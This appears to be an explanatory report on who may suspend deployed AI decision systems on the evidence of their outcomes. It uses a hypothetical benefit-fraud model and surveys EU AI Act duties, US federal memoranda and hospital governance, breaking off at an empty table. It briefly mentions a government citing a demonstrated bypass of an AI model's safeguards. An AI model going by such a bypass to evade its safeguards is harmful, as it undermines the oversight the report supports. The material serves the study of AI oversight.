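# Human authority to suspend deployed AI systems on the evidence of their outcomes

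## What suspension authority is and what it requires

Suspension authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to take a deployed AI system out of use, temporarily or permanently. Some hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI systems to sort people give an official or a committee the job of reviewing the results and the power to act on their findings. The reviewer uses outcome data, which are records of what happened to people after the organisation used the system on them, rather than the system's scores on test data.

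A hypothetical housing-benefit agency buys a screening model that scores each new claim for signs of fraud. Claims above a cut-off go to an investigator, and the agency holds the payment until the investigation ends, which takes about six weeks. Every quarter, an analyst draws up a table of results by group. In the latest table, the model flagged 960 of the 16,000 claims from people born in the country that turned out to be honest, and 440 of the 4,000 such claims from people born abroad. The wrongful-flag rate (the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom the system flags) was therefore 6% for native-born claimants and 11% for claimants born abroad. If the rate had been 6% for both groups, 200 fewer people would have waited about six weeks for their rent money. The table goes to the agency's director of claims, who has the authority to switch the model off.

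### Overriding an output and suspending a system

A caseworker at the same agency can also override the model. If she opens a flagged file and finds a payslip showing that the claim is valid, she clears the claim and releases the money. An override is a human decision to set aside one output of a system that stays in use. It helps one household, but the cut-off and the inputs don't change, so the next honest claimant with a similar file gets the same flag. Suspension takes the whole system out of use while leaving open the possibility of restarting it.

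The law professor Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that someone contesting a refused loan or a bad grade wants that decision revisited, whereas halting the model is a "macro-level decision" for cases where it makes systematic errors.

Our caseworker cannot see the disparity in the director's table, however careful she is. She mostly opens flagged files, so she doesn't know how many honest claims from each group went unflagged and can't calculate a rate. Even if the agency showed her the unflagged claims too, she would see too few to be sure. In a quarter she might handle 200 honest claims, 160 from native-born people and 40 from people born abroad. At the true rates, she should expect about ten flags in the first group and four or five in the second. The gap between the groups is five percentage points, but with numbers this small its standard error (the typical size of a chance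 fluctuation) is about 5.3 points. She would often see the same pattern if the model flagged both groups at the same rate. At the true rates, the gap in her files would run the other way in roughly one of every six quarters. Across all 20,000 claims, the standard error falls to about half a point, and the gap is more than nine times that size.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) both illustrate the problem with a hiring example. A system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under the developer's own benchmark. One more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap. The person monitoring the system, or a supervisor, often has discretion over whether to call the batch unfair.

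Reviewing a sample of past cases gets closer to the director's view. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, sampling finds harm only after the fact and can miss errors that affect subgroups the sample barely covers.

For this reason Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors aggregate data, including group fairness, over days or weeks and acts to prevent future harm. One person can do some of both. A radiologist who corrects a wrong scan reading can also report that the same mistake keeps recurring, and a caseworker's hunch may prompt the analyst to break the figures down by country of birth.

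### The range of responses

Besides leaving the system on or suspending it, the director can restrict it to fewer people, tasks or places, or retire it permanently. All of these options depend on a fallback process, which is how the work gets done while the system is off. A suspension also needs restart conditions, which set out what someone must show before the system returns to use.

| Response | What the agency does | What it costs | What the fallback process carries |
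|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Produces the table monthly; adds a second reader for flagged claims | Staff time, while some 200 extra wrongful flags a quarter continue | Nothing yet, but it must be ready if the next table is worse |
| Restrict | Stops scoring some claims, such as those with foreign payslips | Two procedures side by side | The excluded claims |
| Modify | Drops an input, moves the cut-off or retrains the model | Engineering and testing, perhaps by the developer; new errors may appear elsewhere | Some or all claims, unless the old version runs on during the repair |
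| Suspend | Stops scoring all claims until the model meets the restart conditions | Staff hours on every claim; fraud the model would have caught | Every claim, for an uncertain period |
| Retire | Removes the model for good | The money already spent, and any contract penalties | Every claim, until the agency adopts something else |

In a hospital, different people may be responsible for these responses. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for detecting bleeding in head scans. The radiologist overrides a wrong output, the radiology governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor.

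The fallback column is the most important one for organisations to fill in, because claims keep arriving and rent still falls due after the director turns the model off. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to avoid, so trained operators bring the plant down in a set order. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a defined minimum of service during an interruption. Our agency might pay all small claims immediately and check them later.

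A fallback can also be unfair. If caseworkers go back to picking suspicious files by instinct, they may flag people born abroad even more often than the model did, and nobody will know unless the analyst keeps producing the table. Restriction can also create a new harm, since moving only the worst-affected claims into a slow manual queue may spare those claimants a wrongful flag but make them wait a long time. An agency with no fallback can, in practice, choose only the option in the top row.

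### Who does what

The company that developed the model is the provider. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the model in its own work, and it holds the records of what happened to claimants. The caseworker is a front-line user. The reviewing body is whoever reads and judges the table. Here that is the director, with an analyst's help, but elsewhere it could be a standing committee. A regulator is separate from all of these and may be able to order a change or a stop, depending on the law.

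Perez notes that deployers are often better placed than providers to detect harm but cannot inspect the model, so they rely on the provider's account of it. A deployer can also suspend only its own use of the model. If thirty other agencies license the same model, they continue to flag people with it.

One person can fill several roles. Several people can also share a role, but each might then leave the job to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with two formally designated overseers when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system.

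Writers on the subject often use three labels for human involvement. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, describes a human in the loop as someone who approves the system's outputs, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors the process and can intervene. The third label, human in command, is looser. It comes from European policy writing and covers authority over the system's activity as a whole, including the decision not to use the system. Suspension authority falls mainly under this third label. A caseworker who clears each flagged claim is in the loop, a shift supervisor who watches the day's flags is on the loop, and the director, who may never open a file, is in command.

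The labels are only a rough guide, since someone on the loop may also have a stop button. The director differs because she acts on evidence from thousands of finished cases. A label also doesn't prove that anyone is exercising judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some organisations put a human in the loop only to meet a formal requirement, in a system not designed to respect that person's decision.

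### Four questions about a power to stop

Perez uses four questions to analyze any power to stop a running system, and intends them to apply to escalators and railways as much as to AI.

Suspension depends partly on what it is technically possible to stop. The agency needs to know whether it can turn off the scoring and still accept claims, or whether a single piece of software does both. It also needs to know whether it can turn off the scoring for only one type of claim. The AI developer Anthropic lacked this kind of selective control in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Suspension also requires dealing with what the system has already done. On the day the director turns the model off, several hundred honest claimants still have payments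 on hold, and somebody has to release those payments.

The agency must also settle who may stop the system, on what conditions and against whose objections. The director formally has that power, but the agency still has to decide who acts when she is away, and whether the finance department, which is counting on the savings, can block her or only appeal afterwards. Perez describes an arrangement from heavy industry that would transfer well. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. At the agency, caseworkers could recommend a suspension and the director could order it.

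It is harder to say what evidence is enough. A trigger is the evidence, fixed in advance or judged at the time, that calls for a decision to restrict, change or suspend a system. The danger on an escalator is visible, and technical standards set the thresholds for a chemical plant in advance, but the director has only a five-point gap from one quarter. She could follow a written rule, such as a gap above three points in two consecutive quarters, or use her judgment. Perez objects that open-ended triggers in AI law often leave the regulated organisation to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and that organisation may prefer to keep the system running.

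Perez's remaining question is whose knowledge counts as evidence for a stop. The analyst has the table. A caseworker may have noticed that the flagged files keep coming from the same few streets, and a local advice centre may have received many complaints. The provider will have test results, which may well be good. In almost all of the AI rules that Perez surveyed, the knowledge relevant to a stop comes from the regulated firm. If the agency likewise accepted only the provider's tests as evidence, the director could hold the power to suspend the system for years without ever having grounds to use it.

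### Oversight and control

The director exercises oversight by reading the table and has control through the switch, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood take their starting definitions from research on company boards. Control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight is monitoring what others do without doing it directly. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm requires control, and that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures.

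An oversight group can advise on a system without having the power to change its use. In 2020, Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Advisers in Poland's job centres had formal authority to override an algorithm but little means of using that authority well. Between 2014 and 2019 the algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers'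 authority covered only single outputs, but authority to suspend a whole system also requires the means to use it well. A director who has no record of a system's outcomes has no sound reason to suspend it, and would be acting on anecdote if she did.

A reviewer who lacks either the knowledge to recognise a harmful system or the power to act on it is not a checkpoint, because the system passes her unchanged. Even having both may not be enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) add a further condition, "fitting intentions", which means that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Aviation suggests how much can depend on the person's decision. When a landing approach becomes unstable, the rules require the pilot to break it off and go around, and the pilot has full authority and an aircraft capable of doing so. Yet Perez cites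 a finding that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

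## Laws, policies and standards that say who may stop a system

The director of claims can switch her model off because her agency gave her that power. Whether the law requires her to use it depends on where she works. From December 2027, EU law will require an organisation to suspend a high-risk AI system when it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. US federal agencies already have to discontinue some systems, but mainly for lacking required safeguards. Neither set of rules specifies which official decides or sets a maximum acceptable disparity.

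### The stop function in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. AI in some products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. Our housing-benefit model would probably fall under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits.

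*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

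The stop button is the nearest thing in Article 14 to suspension, but the article only requires that the product can be stopped and has no rule about when anyone must stop it. A stop button also suits a machine that moves, such as a robot arm, better than the agency's model, which scores claims in batches. Stopping the model just means sending the next batch to caseworkers unscored, and the several hundred honest claimants whose payments are on hold would still be waiting. Perez points out that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. For a benefits agency, a sensible definition of a safe state would include releasing those payments, but Article 14 does not require this.

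Recital 73 of the EU AI Act goes a little further than the binding text, though recitals only explain the Act's purpose and do not bind anyone by themselves. It says systems should include mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", or whether to stop a system that does not perform as intended. A provider could meet this by adding a report of wrongful flags by group to the agency's dashboard. But the binding text refers only to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and a steady five-point gap between groups might be none of these, because the model may be working exactly as it did in the provider's tests.

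### The deployer's duty to suspend

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. The article does not specify what the authority must cover, so an agency might argue that it complies by letting caseworkers clear flagged claims, even if nobody below the chief executive can turn off the model. Deployers may also organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so they could give the power to stop the system to a shift supervisor, a director or a committee.

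The duty to suspend falls on the deployer as an organisation. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk when used as instructed, it must suspend use. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

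"Reason to consider" and "may" set a low standard of proof, and a deployer does not have to wait until harm has occurred. "Risk" is harder to apply. The AI Act takes its meaning from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm people to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The Act applies this to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Our director can be confident that her gap is real, but she would still have to judge whether making 200 extra people a quarter wait for their rent money is beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Two directors with identical tables could defend different answers.

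The duty to suspend also covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If caseworkers treat a flag as proof of fraud against the manual's instructions, the agency is breaking its separate duty to use the system as instructed. The remedy is to correct the caseworkers, and the duty to suspend doesn't clearly apply.

Once a deployer reaches the threshold, Article 26 requires it to suspend use of the system and tell the regulator. The article does not provide for monitoring the system more closely or restricting it to fewer claims, although an agency that stopped scoring foreign payslips might argue that it had suspended the use that caused the risk. A director who writes in a memo that the table gives her reason to think the model endangers claimants' rights has therefore committed her agency to both steps. If she instead files the table as "under review", the agency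 can keep the model running and claim that it has not yet formed a view. This gives a deployer that wants the savings a motive to leave the question open, or never to produce the table.

Article 26 has a separate rule for serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination could be such a breach. The deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This rule adds no duty to suspend, though a deployer that had identified a serious incident would usually also have reason to suspect a continuing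 risk.

Banks and other financial institutions that deploy AI systems can meet the monitoring duty by following the existing governance rules in financial services law. Police forces that deploy them do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

Article 26 sets no conditions for restarting a system after a suspension. It also doesn't require deployers to have a fallback process, or give them any duty towards people the system has already harmed. It requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum may be too short if the rule for suspending a system depends on several months of results. Suppose the director acts only on a gap above three points in two consecutive quarters, January to March and April to June. She can't receive the second table before July, when an agency that kept its logs for only six months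 would already be deleting January's.

A much firmer rule covers police who use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police conducting a targeted search for a suspect must, with some exceptions, get authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule therefore specifies who decides, what triggers the stop and what police must do afterwards. But a refusal is more like an override than a suspension, because it ends only one search and police can still use the same system in other cases.

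### Stops by providers and authorities

Only the provider or a regulator can reach the thirty other agencies that license the same model.

Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its high-risk system, as appropriate, if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If it learns that the system presents a risk, it must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, if any.

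In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers systems that deployers already have, and can mean returning them, taking them out of service or disabling their use. The difference matters to claimants because, after a withdrawal, the thirty agencies could go on flagging people with the copies they own.

The evidence for a provider's decision should come largely from the monitoring after sale that Article 72 requires. Providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can spot any need for corrective or preventive action. A provider with thirty customers could in principle find a disparity that a small agency has too few claims to detect. But the provider would depend on those agencies for the data, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

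Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national market surveillance authorities. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaches the Act, it orders the company or agency responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If they don't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system on the national market. Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly classed a system as not high-risk, Article 81 with disagreements between countries over a national measure, and Article 83 with formal failings such as a missing CE mark, the label that shows conformity with EU rules.

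Article 82 may be the most useful of these for addressing disparities. It lets an authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Our housing model could have complete documentation, representative training data and a working stop button, and still flag people born abroad nearly twice as often as other people.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It supervises the deployers of those systems only if they belong to the same company as the provider.

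Where it has jurisdiction, the office can order a company to withdraw or recall a system. It can also make the company explain the system and keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Few other provisions in the Act would preserve evidence during a dispute. Before deciding that the company has broken the rules, the office must send it preliminary findings, and the office can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. If the company ignores an order, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

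A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. If our housing model were such a system, it would wrongly flag about 270 extra people born abroad during those four months, unless the agencies using it suspended it.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

Hardly any of these European duties bind our director yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that providers would follow and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late.

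The delay covers only part of the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that the EU postponed almost all of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 20 and 26. The articles on monitoring after sale and authorities' powers are in a different chapter and have applied since August 2026.

| Provision | Who acts | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
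| Article 14 | Provider | A way for overseers to stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 20 | Provider | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers; suspension and notice when there is a risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Provider | Monitoring after sale | August 2026 |
| Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities | Evaluation, orders, bans and recalls | August 2026 |
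| Article 4a | Provider or deployer | Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | July 2026 |

Articles 72 and 79 to 83 have little practical effect on high-risk systems for now. The rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed sections, so on the most natural reading no system has that status yet. That leaves providers with no high-risk systems to monitor and authorities with no high-risk requirements to enforce. Authorities can already act against practices that the Act bans outright, and ordinary discrimination law still applies to the housing agency. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

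Some systems will stay outside the rules even after that. If a provider lawfully put the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. An unchanged hiring tool first put on sale in 2026 could therefore reach new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant design change would end the exemption, which gives providers a reason to leave an old product unchanged even when a redesign would make it fairer.

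One change in the Omnibus did help reviewers immediately, by letting deployers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. To check whether a system treats groups unequally, an organisation may need records of ethnic origin, religion or health, which EU data protection law restricts as special categories of personal data. The original Act let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose. In explaining the change, the European Union mentioned risk-scoring tools that can keep certain groups from public services.

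The conditions are strict. The deployer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Our analyst could probably send the provider a summary table, but not the records behind it, so the provider would have to trust the agency's calculation or reproduce the problem with its own data. The deletion rule could also hinder a later inquiry into whether the repair worked.

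Deployers may look for bias in this way, but the same article expressly leaves this optional. The duty to suspend applies when an agency has reason to think its system presents a risk, but nothing in the Act specifically requires the agency to produce the table that would give it that reason.

### The American duty to discontinue

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to stop some systems. This duty predates the EU's delay. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and its risk rules exempt the intelligence services.

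Those rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Several uses are presumed to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services, so a federal version of our housing model would start in this category. Having a caseworker review each flag would not by itself remove it. An official could still document that the scores aren't a principal basis for holding payments, but the agency's Chief AI Officer could reverse that finding at any time.

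Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document minimum practices for each high-impact use. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from users and the public. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

A missing safeguard therefore triggers the duty to stop, and the gap in the director's table might not count as one. If her agency has tested the model, signed the assessment, trained the caseworkers and set up an appeals process, it could report that it complies despite the gap. The monitoring rule also requires "appropriate mitigations" for adverse impacts, so ignoring the gap arguably breaks it, but the memorandum does not define an appropriate mitigation. More broadly, the memorandum's introduction requires agencies to have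 a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and to cease using it if they cannot properly mitigate the risk, but the memorandum doesn't define an appropriate level either.

M-25-21 lets an agency restart a system once it has brought the system into compliance, whereas the EU's duty to suspend has no restart condition. Compliance is easy to check when the problem was a missing training course, but the condition is little help with a disparity because the memorandum sets no figure that the agency must reach.

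The monitoring rule calls for testing and "periodic human review" only where feasible, and each agency chooses the interval. Before deployment, someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to an official who signs to accept the risk, so one identifiable person takes responsibility for using the system with its known flaws. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for the programme's results. That person knows the work but may have savings targets that depend on the model.

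Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice, and can't delegate the decision. A waiver needs a written assessment of the particular system. The officer must conclude that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary.

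M-25-21 sets out who may excuse a system from the rules much more carefully than who must turn it off. It assigns the duty to discontinue a system to "the agency", and the Chief AI Officer's listed tasks include overseeing compliance but not ordering a shutdown. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose rent money an agency delayed could not rely on it in court. Enforcement therefore depends on the agency and the White House.

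Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency must still let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes some sense, because an agency can learn a system's real effects only by using it on people. But it sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, and an agency is unlikely to let people opt out of a fraud screen. A six-month pilot of our housing model in a single region could affect thousands of claimants.

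### How the American rules on discrimination changed

The current memorandum replaced the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which would have required something very like the director's table. Agencies had to assess how AI that affected people's rights performed in real-world conditions and whether its performance differed significantly across demographic groups. They then had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions, consistent with applicable law.

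| | M-24-10 (2024, no longer in force) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of groups | Required, in real-world conditions | Not specifically required; the impact assessment covers effects on civil rights |
| Discrimination as a reason to stop | Explicit, if the agency cannot adequately mitigate the risk | Covered only by the general duty to cease use when proper mitigation is not possible |
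| Human review | At least yearly and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Extra time to comply | One extension of up to a year | No extension procedure |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards | Exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions |

Under M-25-21, impact assessments must still describe any planned measures against discrimination, and monitoring should detect effects that may violate civil rights law. But an analyst can look for violations without comparing error rates, for example by counting complaints, and most of our wrongly flagged claimants cannot know that the model flags other groups less often. By dropping the required comparison, the government made agencies less likely to find the evidence for stopping a system.

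Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to offering remedies and appeals afterwards. Appeals correct single outputs, so they can't replace a review of the whole system. Both memoranda allow waivers on the same two grounds in the same words, although Langevin considers the new standard more permissive. The new rules are looser in their pilot exemption and review requirement, and they omit the comparison of groups. They are stricter in one respect, because an agency that missed the deadline could no longer ask for another year.

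Langevin examined four agency plans published before the April 2026 deadline, which give some idea of how agencies expected to use this discretion. The Department of Labor and the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. did not expect any waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had any. The offender supervision agency was still developing its waiver policy and its procedure for high-impact AI, so its forecast is hard to rely on.

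These plans were forecasts, so they do not show how many systems agencies excused or shut down after the deadline. The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver, or a statement that there are none, but does not require them to announce when they discontinue a system. Even if an agency published everything required, an outsider who saw no waivers could not easily tell whether every system had complied or the agency had discontinued the ones that failed.

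Agencies' past performance is a reason for some doubt. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. Nearly half of agencies had not published a required inventory of their AI uses, although they were demonstrably using machine learning. Some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff, but others are only acting in the post or also hold an unrelated job, and they may not have time to look for systems that should be stopped.

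### Other statutes and voluntary standards

Few American laws deal with stopping an AI system, outside the federal government's own use of AI. Congress has not created a general power to halt AI. A bill introduced there in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of certain models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. According to Perez, state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a system. Colorado's SB 26-189, for example, gives people a right to human review of a decision, but the system stays in use whatever the reviewer concludes.

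When the US government wanted to restrict access to two Anthropic models quickly in June 2026, it had to use export controls, a power from outside AI regulation. Its directive barred foreign nationals from using the models. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". An executive order on advanced AI from earlier that month does not state who may order a deployment to halt, so it would not have settled the dispute.

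South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez cites, allows for the "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services". "Emergency shutdown" suggests sudden danger, so a disparity like our director's, which shows up only after a quarter's claims have been processed, would fit the term poorly.

Voluntary standards come closer to addressing the director's problem. Under MANAGE 2.4 of the AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an organisation should have working mechanisms, and people with clear responsibility, for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. This covers outcome data as well as technical faults, but the organisation defines the intended use. If the agency describes its model's purpose as "detecting fraud",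 the model may fulfil that purpose while flagging honest people at unequal rates. If the purpose were "detecting fraud without burdening any group of honest claimants more than others", the same unequal rates would be grounds for stopping the model.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to set its own objectives, monitor its systems and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has a process for doing this, but the certificate doesn't show that it has chosen a sensible trigger for suspending a system.

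### How much the law should settle

The EU and US texts are fairly typical. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate an interruption, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume.

The figure of seven in forty partly reflects which documents were surveyed, since a voluntary instrument such as the NIST framework cannot contain a binding requirement. Perez also focuses mainly on AI agents that act across many companies' systems, where a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere. Coordination matters less when one agency scores its own claims on its own computers. The other two omissions apply fully to the housing model. If the agency deletes its logs, nobody can work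 out what went wrong, and without restart conditions the director may be pressed to restart the model as soon as the backlog grows.

There is a reasonable case for leaving such details to deployers. A law that forced a stop at any three-point gap would shut down models in small offices, where chance alone often produces a gap that size, yet a three-point gap in missed brain bleeds might be far too much for a hospital to tolerate. The people who run a service also know what happens when it stops. The European Union made a similar argument when it dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, saying that providers could then fit their monitoring to their own organisation. Detailed rules also cost small organisations more, relative to their size, and some would complete the paperwork and do little else.

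This case has the same weakness that Perez finds in open-ended triggers, which is that the deployer may prefer to keep the system running. An agency that is free to choose its own trigger can set it so high that it never has to act, or set none and decide each time that the evidence falls short. Poorer agencies may also have the weakest safeguards, and Langevin worries that these agencies include those whose tools place the heaviest burden on people with low incomes.

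Langevin distinguishes flexibility in evaluating risks from flexibility in procedure. Agencies need room to evaluate risks in their own setting, because a fault in a clinical tool does different damage from a fault in a benefits system, but they don't necessarily need as much freedom over their procedures. A law could require every deployer to name the person who may suspend a system, write down what evidence would lead to a suspension, and state what must happen before a restart, while letting the deployer set the specific numbers.

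The American waiver rule shows that a government can write a requirement of this kind. It names one officer and requires written reasons specific to a particular system, a new certification every year and a public summary, without deciding in advance which waivers are justified. The same procedure for suspension would require our director to record each year why a five-point gap was or was not enough to switch the model off.

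## How organisations write down the power to stop and keep it working

The law leaves most of the details to deployers, so the director's agency has to decide how her power works. With a good written rule, a new analyst knows where to send the table, and an engineer knows whose order to follow at two in the morning. Hospitals have published more about such rules than welfare agencies or employers have.

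Even hospitals have little detailed guidance to copy. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group led by clinicians, issued guidance in September 2025. It has seven elements, including governance structures and ongoing monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the guidance recommends an AI committee and testing on local patients but leaves many details to each organisation.

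### The parts of a decision right

A decision right is a written rule about who may make a particular decision and how. For suspension, it should cover who receives the outcome data, who recommends a stop, who decides, who carries out the decision and who may overrule it. It also needs time limits, a fallback process and restart conditions.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes rules for AI tools that interpret heart tests. Each tool would have a named clinical owner and answer to an oversight body with clinical, technical, safety and legal staff. Before launch, this body would approve the tool's uses, the measures to monitor and the procedures for restricting, suspending or withdrawing it. Possible triggers include "unacceptable subgroup disparities" and a rise in false positives. However, the minimum requirements don't include a deputy, a deadline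 or a restart test. Ngwu illustrates the framework with a worked example rather than testing it in a hospital.

Dividing the work between several people makes it harder for the decision-maker to quietly ignore a table of bad results, because others receive the data too. It also lets a nurse who notices a problem formally recommend a stop, instead of having to persuade the decision-maker informally. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, who together have the necessary knowledge, are jointly responsible for each model.

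ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a survey brief from the US government's health-IT office, reports that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. The survey did not cover who could stop a model, so a hospital that named four might still have one clear decision-maker for that, or none.

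### A charter for a hospital risk model

Suppose a 400-bed hospital uses a model that scores every adult inpatient each hour for the risk of sudden deterioration. A high score pages a rapid-response nurse, who goes to the bedside. The hospital worries that the model will send more pages than the nurses can answer, and that it will miss patients in some groups more often than in others. Its charter might look like this, with numbers that another hospital could reasonably change:

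| Part | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
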